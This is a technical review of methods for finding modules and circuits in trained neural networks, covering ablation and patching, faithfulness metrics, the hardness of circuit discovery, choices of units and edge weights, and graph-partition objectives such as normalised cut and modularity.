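# Finding modules and circuits in trained neural networks: algorithms, hardness and guarantees

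## Modules, circuits and the two search problems

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Nobody assigns jobs to the network's units, so researchers have to search for any working parts it has. They do this in two ways. They can divide the whole network into modules, which are groups of units that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. Or they can start from one thing the network does, such as finishing a certain kind of sentence, and extract the circuit, which is the small part of the network that produces that behaviour. Circuit work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

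### From neurons to a computation graph

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. A common function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Such a network is already a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight.

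Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. Most circuit work describes it as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP. An attention head takes information from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another, while the MLP works on each token separately. Components only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting values and the outputs of all earlier components. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

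A late component's input is a sum of terms from earlier components, so it has an edge from every one of them, not just from its neighbours. Under the rule in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a head receives edges from everything in earlier layers, an MLP receives those plus edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives edges from everything. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The paper reports that 1,158 edges make up 3.56% of this model's graph, which puts the total at about 32,500. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts over 79,000 edges for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters.

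The nodes can also be coarser or finer than this (whole layers, say, or single neurons). "Computation graph" covers all of these choices.

### A behaviour to search for

Many experiments on circuits use a small task called indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The input is an incomplete sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. A short procedure solves the task by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice and outputting the one that is left.

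Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This scoring is generous because it ignores every word except the two names. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, had the models generate their answers instead, and GPT-2 small got 92% while the far larger Llama-3.1 8B got only 71%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to examine GPT-2 small's errors, which occurred on about a fifth of the sentences in its run.

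### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a unit matters for a behaviour by overwriting its value and checking whether the output changes. Ablation replaces the value with zero or an average, while patching replaces it with the unit's value on another input.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the difference with an example of three components. Adding numbers makes the example easier to follow. Neurons A and B both feed neuron C, and only C feeds the output. A and B are both 2 on a "clean" prompt and both 1 on a "corrupted" prompt, which is similar but has the relevant fact changed. C adds its two inputs, subtracts a threshold, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 3, C outputs 1 only if both inputs are 2 (an AND). With a threshold of 2, C outputs 1 if either input is 2 (an OR).

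| Run | A, B | C as AND | C as OR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean prompt, nothing changed | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt, nothing changed | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean prompt, A patched from the corrupted run | 1, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt, A patched from the clean run | 2, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean prompt, A ablated to its mean | 1.5, 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clean prompt, A ablated to zero | 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |

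Patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether A is necessary. Patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether A is sufficient. In the AND case A is necessary but not sufficient, and in the OR case it is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who ran only one of the tests would miss A in one of the two networks. Real models also contain OR-like arrangements. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1 8B that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them has almost no effect on the prediction, but removing all six badly disrupts it.

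The bottom row of the table shows a different problem. In the OR network, zero ablation of A switches C off, even though B alone can carry the signal. This happens because C's threshold depends on A being at least 1, and A is never zero in normal operation. Wang and colleagues suspected a similar problem when zero ablation gave them noisy results. They switched to averages computed over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar but remove the information about which name is repeated. Mueller and colleagues prefer patching because it only sets a component to values it would actually take.

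*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines patching a node as changing what all of its successors receive, and patching an edge as changing what only one successor receives.

### The two problems

The partitioning problem takes a number k and a graph of units, where a weight A_ij measures how strongly units i and j are connected. The goal is to put every unit into exactly one of k groups so that the connections between groups are as weak as possible, usually after correcting for group size. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) states the problem this way for trained image classifiers. It uses the absolute values of the learned weights as edge weights and applies the normalised cut, which adds up the share of each group's edge weight that leaves the group.

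The circuit problem starts from a network M, a set of inputs on which the behaviour appears, a measure of distance between outputs, a tolerance δ, and a rule for setting values outside the circuit. C(x) is the output on input x when only the circuit C computes normally and the rule sets all other values. The task is to find the smallest C such that C(x) is within δ of M(x) on the given inputs. Some papers require this for every input, others only on average.

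Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study a simplified version of the problem. Given an MLP, one input and a size limit u, the task is to return a circuit of at most u neurons that produces exactly the same output, or report that none exists. These circuits are standalone, meaning they must work with the rest of the network removed. A circuit that works only when the rest of the network supplies averages or patched values is a weaker finding, because those values can carry a lot of information.

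A partition divides the whole network into modules, while a circuit is a part of the network that is sufficient for a particular behaviour. There are good reasons to doubt that one search could find both.

Filan and colleagues compute their partition from the weights alone, so it isn't specific to any behaviour. If a large weight comes from a neuron that stays at zero on every IOI sentence, a partition will keep the two ends of that edge together, but an IOI circuit can drop the edge. A small weight can be decisive if the activation it multiplies is large. A behaviour may also use a few units from each of several modules. Clustering by behaviour instead of by weights reduces the difference between modules and circuits but doesn't eliminate it. Shilov and colleagues group neurons that are repeatedly influential on the same prompts, and they still have to test each group on new prompts, both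 by removing it and by removing the other MLP neurons in its layers. Groups that passed accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of those prompts.

Circuits do not give a partition either. A circuit leaves most units unassigned, two circuits can share units, and the definition of a circuit does not require weak connections between it and the rest of the network.

### Faithful, complete, minimal

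Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and later work has mostly kept the names while changing the formulas. Faithfulness compares the circuit's average logit difference with the whole model's. Their IOI circuit of 26 heads fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. Mueller and colleagues instead subtract the score with everything ablated from both the circuit's score and the full model's score, then divide the first result by the second, so an empty circuit gets 0 and the full model gets 1. Both measures are hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method, since *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes in method often shift the score significantly.

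Completeness tests whether a circuit is missing parts. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough for the task, each one alone is faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the same set of nodes K from the circuit and from the model, and require the two to behave similarly for every choice of K. If the candidate is just the first circuit, removing that circuit from both leaves the candidate empty, while the model still works because it has the second.

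Minimality is meant to rule out superfluous parts. In their version, each node must make a clear difference once some suitable set of other nodes has been removed. By that standard the two parallel circuits together are minimal, although one would be enough. The circuit problem as stated above would return only one of them. "Minimal" therefore has several meanings, some stricter than others, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest circuit.

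### Why not try everything?

Each unit is either in a circuit or out of it, so n units give 2ⁿ possible circuits. For 12 units that is 4,096, which a computer can check almost instantly. For 100 units it is about 10³⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second. Fixing the circuit's size in advance still leaves too many candidates, since there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. With 32,500 edges, the number of subsets has almost 9,800 digits. Partitions are also too numerous to check, as 100 units can be split into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Testing a finished circuit can also involve a large search. A set of 26 heads has 67 million subsets to try as K, and Wang and colleagues sampled from them instead of checking them all.

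A clever algorithm need not try every possibility, and complexity theory studies when such an algorithm can exist. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it was hard to find. The one-input circuit problem is an example, because checking a proposed circuit only requires running it once, comparing the outputs and counting the neurons. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. No polynomial-time algorithm solves such a problem unless P equals NP, which few researchers expect. Minimising the normalised cut exactly and solving the one-input circuit problem are both NP-hard.

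If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, checking a proposed circuit becomes hard as well. Questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs agree?" make up the class one level above NP, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is among the hardest in that class. These are worst-case results, so the problem could be easier for a particular trained network.

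An approximation guarantee is a proved limit on how far an algorithm's answer can be from the best one. An additive guarantee limits the difference between them. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 edges, an additive guarantee of 5 means the algorithm finds a circuit with at most 1,005. A multiplicative guarantee limits the ratio, so a guarantee of 2 means the circuit has at most 2,000 edges. Algorithms without a proved limit are called heuristics, and they may still work well.

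### What a guarantee is about

A guarantee can concern the value of a graph objective, for instance that a partition's normalised cut is within some factor of the lowest possible. Such a bound is not evidence that the groups do anything recognisable, because every graph has a best partition, even one with random weights.

A guarantee about a circuit can concern its agreement with the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that a circuit's output stays within δ of the network's for every input in a continuous region, with the units outside the circuit held at set values. This is much stronger than agreement on a sample of prompts, but it doesn't ensure that the circuit is small, because the whole network agrees perfectly with itself.

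A claim about a circuit can also concern its size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish several grades, from a circuit with at least one part it cannot lose without becoming unfaithful to a circuit for which no smaller faithful one exists. Any such claim depends on the test of faithfulness, since a circuit that is provably the smallest to pass on 100 prompts may fail on the next one. It also depends on how size is measured. Under the rules in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), including a node counts the same as including all of its outgoing edges, and including one neuron counts as the corresponding fraction of that. A small circuit may also not be unique, because networks have redundancy. Chen and colleagues found two standalone IOI circuits in GPT-2 small that both have perfect accuracy but share just 4.1% of their combined edges.

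## Choosing the units and the strength of their connections

Before searching for modules or circuits, a researcher chooses which parts of the network to treat as nodes and how to measure the strength of the connection between each pair. A clustering algorithm uses only these measurements, so two researchers who choose differently can correctly cluster the same trained network and get different modules.

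### Edges from the weights alone

The easiest connection strengths to use are the absolute values of the weights, since training has already produced them. Filan and colleagues set A_ij = |w_ij| for neurons in adjacent layers and zero for every other pair. In convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers, their units are channels. Each channel slides small grids of weights over its input and produces a map of activations, one for each position. The weights from one channel to a channel in the next layer form a single grid, often 3 by 3, and the edge weight is the grid's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the network also rescales each channel between layers (batch normalisation), the method divides the weights by the channel's running standard deviation and multiplies them by the learned scaling factor.

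Using the sizes of the weights as connection strengths takes very little compute, because it needs no data and never runs the network. But it ignores biases and signs, so a connection that excites a neuron counts the same as one that suppresses it. Scaling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down can also change the edges without changing any output. Some networks that Filan and colleagues trained with a penalty on squared weights had a normalised cut close to zero, apparently because a few small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks until the problem went away. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe most of the network, but anyone who finds a very low cut should check the group sizes before interpreting it.

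In a transformer, most pairs of units have no weight between them at all. A neuron in layer 2 writes to the residual stream along one direction, and a neuron in layer 9 reads from the stream along another. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well the two match. If W is the matrix through which one component writes and R is the matrix through which a later one reads, then

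coupling = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. For two neurons it is just the absolute cosine of the angle between the written direction and the read direction. A pair of attention heads gets three values, because the later head reads the stream in three ways: for its queries and its keys, which together determine where it attends, and for its values, which determine what it moves.

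A coupling is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give. If one side's directions are rotated at random, the squared coupling averages exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. GPT-2 small has d = 768, so chance would give a coupling of about 0.036. Wang also derives the exact variance and converts each squared coupling into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below chance. Strongly negative scores are also informative, because they mark pairs whose directions overlap much less than chance would predict. Scoring all 630 million eligible pairs in GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Scoring the 130 billion pairs in Pythia-6.9B, a larger research model, takes 11 minutes.

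Dividing by ‖R‖ and ‖W‖ gives a component that barely writes anything the same coupling as one that writes a lot in the same directions. A high coupling shows only that the weights allow one component to affect the other, and the two might never be active on the same text.

### Edges from activity

An alternative is to run the network and see which units behave alike. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) build graphs both from weights and from activations. For the activation graph, they run a validation set through the network and use the squared Spearman correlation between two neurons as the edge weight. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of raw values, so it doesn't assume a linear relationship, which there is no particular reason to expect between neurons in a nonlinear network. For example, if one neuron takes the values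 1, 2, 3 and 100 on four inputs and another takes 1, 2, 3 and 4, their squared Spearman correlation is 1, while their squared Pearson correlation is only 0.62. They use values from before the ReLU because how negative a neuron is may carry information.

This graph can connect neurons in any two layers, so it is much denser than a weight graph. A network with 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs. Squaring discards the sign again. The larger problem is that two neurons can be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other, as when both detect the same curve in an image. A different set of images could also give different edges.

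It also isn't clear that an active neuron is doing anything important. Shilov and colleagues therefore start from an attribution score. For neuron j on prompt x, with activation h_j and most likely next token ŷ, the score is

a_j(x) = |h_j · ∂log p(ŷ | x) / ∂h_j|.

The derivative of the log probability with respect to a neuron's activation measures how sensitive the prediction is to that neuron. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the log probability would change if the neuron were zero. The method computes this score at the last token of each of 10 million prompts and keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt. It then counts, for each pair of neurons, the prompts for which both were kept.

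Raw counts of shared prompts would favour neurons that make the list on many prompts, so the edge weight is a z-score that corrects for each neuron's frequency. In a simplified version of the calculation, two independent neurons that each make the list on 1,000 of the 10 million prompts would share 0.1 prompts on average, so sharing five is about 15 standard deviations above the mean. If each makes the list on a million prompts, the mean is 100,000, and sharing 100,500 is only 1.6 standard deviations above it. Shilov and colleagues keep a pair if it shares at least five prompts and has a z-score of at least 8.

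They also tested whether the score needed the gradient, in a smaller run on one million prompts. With the score above, the neuron groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 9.94% of test prompts. Using gradients alone lowered this to 6.31%. Ranking neurons by activation alone gave 2.72%, which was no better than the chance level of 2.91% they measured by shuffling neurons between groups.

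The gradient requires a backward pass for every prompt, and it only describes small changes. In the OR network from the previous section, neuron C is at its maximum on the clean prompt. A small change to A or B has no effect on C, so both get a score of zero even though removing both would switch C off. Real networks usually saturate less abruptly, and the method found the redundant neurons that favour vowels after "an". But it can't find a mechanism that works across several tokens, because it only covers the last one.

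### What drives a unit and what it affects

Correlation and attribution define similarity between units in different ways. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call a measure upstream if it depends on what activates the units, and downstream if it depends on how the units affect the output. They compare two measures of each kind. Below, h_i is the activation of unit i, x is the input, y is the vector of outputs, L is the loss (the error that training minimises), and averages are taken over a dataset.

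- Covariance, upstream: S_ij = |cov(h_i, h_j)|
- Input sensitivity, upstream: S_ij = |average of (∂h_i/∂x) · (∂h_j/∂x)|
- Output sensitivity, downstream: S_ij = |average of (∂y/∂h_i) · (∂y/∂h_j)|
- Loss Hessian, downstream: S_ij = |average of ∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j|

Input sensitivity is high if the same small changes to the input move both units. Output sensitivity is high if both units push the outputs in the same or opposite directions. The Hessian measures whether the effect of one unit on the loss depends on the value of the other. Each measure also has a normalised version, which divides by √(S_ii S_jj) so that a few highly variable units don't dominate.

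The measures can easily disagree. For example, two neurons in a digit classifier might both respond to a closed loop, but one raises the score for "8" and the other raises the score for "0". They are nearly identical upstream, but their effects on the output have nothing in common. Conversely, two neurons might respond to different strokes but both raise the score for "7".

Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. Each had two hidden layers of 64 units. They clustered each layer with all eight versions of the measures, choosing the partition with the highest modularity score Q they could find for each, and compared the results. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families, though the researchers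 had expected broad agreement. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so learning can't explain all of it. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training.

They also expected dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, to spread functions out and lower Q. But it raised Q more than any other technique they tried, because it made groups of units behave like near copies of each other. A high Q can therefore come from redundancy instead of a division of labour.

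These networks are tiny, and digit recognition may not have a natural modular solution. Still, the result is a good reason to name the similarity measure whenever we describe a network's modules. The measures also differ in how much computation they need. Covariance needs only forward passes, output sensitivity needs a derivative for each output, and the full Hessian needs roughly one extra backward pass per unit on every input. Computing the full Hessian is practical with 64 units in a layer, but much less so with 14,336, the number in each MLP layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

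### Are neurons the right units?

All of these measures can use single neurons as nodes. A long-standing objection is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes several possible causes. One is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Another is that the features are exactly perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. The network might also represent features nonlinearly, or not have separate features at all. The cause matters because a rotation would line up misaligned features with the neurons, but it can't give each feature its own dimension when there are more features than dimensions.

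As evidence of polysemanticity, the post cites an attempt to explain GPT-2's 307,000 neurons with GPT-4. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Some of the failures may be due to the limits of GPT-4, a 2023 model, or to neurons whose roles are coherent but hard to describe in a sentence.

The most popular response has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers can then use the features as nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether SAEs are necessary. They took pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how far Llama 3.1 8B scored the correct verb form above the incorrect one. For each type of unit,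 they ranked the units by attribution on 300 pairs, kept the top ones, set the others to their averages, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

The researchers argue that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly by using the MLP's output after its projection back to the width of the residual stream. Using the neuron activations before that projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the MLP's nonlinearity, which acts on each activation separately and so encourages features to align with neurons (a "privileged basis"). The projected output has no such preferred directions. They also replaced the usual attribution method, integrated gradients, with RelP. Integrated gradients averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, while RelP treats the network's nonlinear operations as linear when computing gradients and needs one backward pass instead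 of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to SAE features.

Neurons are already part of the model, which gives them clear advantages over SAE features if they do equally well. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, leaving an error term that nobody can interpret. Their features can also split into narrower ones, and keeping them up to date as the model trains takes extra computation.

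The experiment doesn't establish that each of the 200 neurons has a meaning of its own. A small set of polysemantic neurons could control the verb, and identifying them would not explain much. Subject-verb agreement is also easy and frequent, and Shilov and colleagues speculate that behaviours like this may be the ones that end up in few neurons. Their neuron groups leave about nine in ten prompts unexplained, although their search probably missed some groups. However, they also point to 2026 work by Tigges and colleagues, who found sparse neuron computation in the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Comparisons between candidate units are still rare for complicated behaviours, and the question remains open there.

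### Changing the basis

If a network's functions lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, a change of coordinates should separate them. For example, if two neurons have activations h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, where a belongs to one function and b to another, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives one coordinate that depends only on a and one that depends only on b. If instead h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, no rotation separates a from b, because their directions aren't perpendicular. A general invertible linear map still can, since h₁ − h₂ = a and h₂ = b.

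In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) learn a matrix Q that converts an activation vector h into z = Qh, and divide z into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. Q may be a permutation (which only regroups neurons), a rotation, or an invertible map with a limit on how unevenly it stretches space. In recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, they train Q so that each function's block alone is enough for its task. They then set one block to zero, convert back with Q⁻¹, and test whether only the matching task suffers. For pretrained vision and language models, they train Q on examples that share one property but not the other, such as two different scenes in the same artistic style.

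Their clearest result comes from recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compare two tasks that should have nothing in common: responding opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. With the softplus activation function (a smooth version of ReLU), grouping neurons already separates the tasks, scoring 0.59, where 0 means no separation. With tanh, an S-shaped function, grouping neurons by how much they vary in each task scores 0.00. The table gives the results for tanh and for two pretrained models.

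| Allowed change | Tanh networks, separation of tasks | Swin-Base, style ratio | Swin-Base, content ratio | Language model, syntax | Language model, meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible map | 0.47 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

For Swin-Base, an image model, the style ratio is how much more often an image's nearest neighbours share its style in the style block than in the content block, and the content ratio is the reverse. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The language scores measure each block's relative advantage at retrieving the nearest sentence with the same grammar or the same meaning. (The paper attributes them to GPT-2 XL in its text and to Pythia 410M in the caption.)

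The tanh result qualifies the privileged-basis argument. Tanh also acts on each neuron separately, but the tasks don't line up with neurons, so this kind of nonlinearity encourages alignment without guaranteeing it.

An invertible map can separate any two directions that aren't parallel, so its success is weak evidence without the limit on stretching, the held-out data and the ablations. The ablations covered only the recurrent networks. For vision and language, the results show that the blocks contain different information, but not that the model uses them separately. The method also requires someone to name two functions in advance and supply suitable training examples, so it can't fully partition an unfamiliar network. The leftover block can hold information relevant to both tasks, not just noise.

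### Decomposing the weights

A change of basis still describes activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, break up the weights themselves. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each piece reads the input along one direction, v, and writes along one direction, u. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

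SPD aims for the network to need as few pieces as possible on any given input. Small auxiliary networks predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece. SPD multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, and trains the decomposition to keep the network's output the same. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, and one with g = 0 can be reduced by any amount. A penalty pushes the importances down, and another loss term makes the pieces add up to the original weights.

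The random amounts are there because two pieces might cancel each other out. Removing both would then do no harm, but removing only one would ruin the output. A method that always removed all the unimportant pieces together would wrongly label both as unnecessary.

SPD's tests use toy networks in which the right answer is known. One network squeezes five features into two dimensions, and a larger version squeezes 40 into ten. In both, SPD recovered one piece per feature, with the right direction (a cosine similarity of 1.000) and a length within about 1% of the correct value. Another toy network uses 50 neurons to approximate 100 separate functions. SPD found 100 pieces in its input weights, each spread over several neurons. In the output weights it found 50 pieces that were active together, which the paper interprets as one larger component. SPD returns only small pieces of single matrices,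 so another method has to group them into larger components, although the grouping was obvious in these toy networks.

Its successor, VPD, scales the idea up to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, keep the random reductions and add adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to damage the output as much as possible. They also penalise pieces that are needed on many inputs, to discourage one piece from doing several jobs. VPD had 38,912 pieces available for the model's 24 weight matrices and ended up using about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token.

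With all of those pieces switched on, the loss on new text is 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. With random reductions it is 2.84, and with only the pieces whose importance exceeds 0.5 it is 3.02, a loss the original model had already reached after 8% of its training computation. Adversarial reductions do more harm. After 20 steps of optimisation, the KL divergence from the original predictions (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, with 0 meaning identical) is 0.83, and after 160 steps it is 25.3. Reducing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore destroys the output. The paper argues that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but this result is some way from its stated ideal that any combination of such pieces should be removable.

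VPD seems to avoid the splitting that affects SAEs. When the number of available pieces was raised from half to four times the standard amount, the number in use, by a stricter count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. VPD also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders, SAE relatives that imitate an MLP's computation, but this advantage disappeared when the methods were trained with matching objectives.

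Attention heads are another common choice of unit. In the model's second attention layer, the pieces of the query and key weights are spread over all six heads. One query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing the query piece sharply reduces that attention. A graph with one node per head would divide this mechanism among several nodes and mix it with whatever else those heads do.

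### Which to choose

For a language model, MLP neurons are a sensible unit to start with. They need no extra training, introduce no reconstruction error, and on at least some behaviours give circuits as small as SAE features do. A learned basis becomes more attractive when neurons fail a causal test or when the thing being studied is clearly spread across them. For the strength of connections, weights are appropriate for studying what the network could do on any input, and attribution for studying what it does on a particular kind of text.

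| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge: absolute weight or filter norm | Needs no data; very cheap | Ignores sign, bias and activity; changes under rescaling |
| Edge: coupling through the residual stream | Covers heads and neurons in any two layers; has an exact chance level | Shows possible communication, not actual use; ignores how strongly a component writes |
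| Edge: correlation of activations | Simple; links distant layers | Confuses a shared cause with a connection; depends on the dataset |
| Edge: co-occurrence of high attribution | Reflects influence on the prediction; corrects for common neurons | Needs many backward passes; gradients can miss redundant units |
| Edge: upstream similarity | Groups units that carry similar information | Says little about their effect on the output |
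| Edge: downstream similarity | Groups units by their effect | More expensive; partly reflects structure present before training |
| Unit: native neuron | Exact and free; small circuits for some behaviours | Often polysemantic; functions may lie at an angle to neurons |
| Unit: SAE feature | Can represent more features than there are neurons | Leaves an error term; features can split |
| Unit: block after a change of basis | Finds functions that no group of neurons isolates | Needs two functions named in advance; flexible maps can separate too easily |
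| Unit: piece of the weights | Can cross heads and handle superposition | Needs costly training; largest test here has 67 million parameters; still needs grouping |

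## What a good partition minimises, and why the exact optimum is hard

Once a researcher has fixed the units and edge weights, finding modules becomes a graph problem, and the researcher must choose a score for comparing partitions. The usual scores all favour weak connections between groups, but a score needs a further criterion, because putting every unit into one group leaves no connections between groups. The scores differ mainly in how they rule out such trivial answers.

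A network with six neurons can show the differences. Its three layers contain neurons a1 and b1, then a2 and b2, then a3 and b3. Each neuron connects to both neurons in the next layer, with weight 1 if the letters match and 0.1 if they don't. The edge weights add up to 4.4, and the obvious modules are the three a's and the three b's.

### The minimum cut

The cut between two groups is the total weight of the edges joining them. Splitting the small network by letter cuts four edges of weight 0.1, so the cut is 0.4. In the source-to-sink minimum cut problem, the goal is to find the smallest cut that puts two given units, the source and the sink, in different groups. With a1 as the source and b1 as the sink, the split by letter gives the smallest cut.

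A computer can solve this problem quickly by treating each weight as the capacity of a pipe and sending as much flow as possible from source to sink. The flow can never exceed the total weight of a cut, because all of it must cross the cut. The algorithm repeatedly finds a path with spare capacity and sends as much flow as will fit, rerouting earlier flow if that helps. When no such path is left, the units that the source can still reach form one side of a cut whose edges are all full. The flow then equals the total weight of that cut, so no cut has a smaller total weight. If the algorithm always picks a shortest available path, the number of rounds grows no faster than the number of nodes times the number of edges, so the running time is polynomial.

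If no source and sink are specified, we can find the two-way split of a graph that cuts the least total edge weight by fixing one unit as the source and trying each of the others as the sink. Hanaka, Kobayashi and Sone (2020) note in *A (probably) optimal algorithm for Bisection on bounded-treewidth graphs* that this problem can be solved in polynomial time if no weight is negative. Taking the absolute values of the weights meets this condition.

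The cut with the smallest total weight is often useless. Suppose the small network has a seventh neuron, c2, connected only to a1 and a3, with weight 0.1 each. Cutting off c2 removes a total weight of 0.2, half as much as splitting by letter, so the minimum cut isolates c2 and leaves the two modules together. Shi and Malik (2000), in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, describe the same problem with grouping the pixels of an image. A network with thousands of units probably has some that are weakly connected, and isolating any one of them can cut less weight than splitting the network along a real boundary.

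A minimum cut with the whole first layer as the source and the whole last layer as the sink finds the narrowest bottleneck between input and output. It can't separate modules that run side by side, because each of them contains part of both layers.

### Balance, n-cut and modularity

The most direct remedy is to fix the group sizes. Balanced partition divides the n units into k groups of at most n/k units each (rounded up) and minimises the total weight between groups. With k = 2 it is called minimum bisection. On the six-neuron network, minimum bisection gives the split by letter, but it would have to break up a module if the true sizes were four and two. There is no particular reason to expect a trained network's modules to be equal in size.

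The normalised cut allows unequal groups but makes small, weakly connected ones expensive. For groups X₁, …, X_k,

n-cut = Σ cut(X_i, everything else) / vol(X_i),

where vol(X_i), the group's volume, is the sum of the total edge weights at its nodes. An edge inside the group therefore counts twice, once for each end. (Some papers halve the whole expression.) Splitting by letter gives 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4 = 0.182. A group containing only c2 would contribute 0.2/0.2 = 1 by itself, because all of its weight leaves the group.

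Filan and colleagues interpret n-cut as a probability. If you pick one of the k groups at random, then pick an edge end in that group with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the chance that the edge leaves the group is n-cut divided by k. For the split by letter, this chance is 0.091, or one in 11.

Dividing by volume does not penalise every small group heavily. Two neurons joined by a weight of 0.1, with a total weight of 0.001 to the rest of the network, would add only 0.005 to the n-cut. Also, n-cut can't be used to choose the number of groups k, since merging two groups never raises it.

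The modularity score Q has no fixed number of groups. Brandes, Delling and colleagues, in *Maximizing Modularity is hard*, write it in a form that extends easily to weighted edges:

Q = Σ [ e(C)/m − (vol(C)/2m)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups C, e(C) is the edge weight inside C, and m is the total edge weight. The squared term is the share that would fall inside the group by chance if every node kept its total weight but its connections were random. Splitting by letter puts 4 of the 4.4 inside groups, and the chance share is 0.5² + 0.5², so Q = 0.909 − 0.5 = 0.409.

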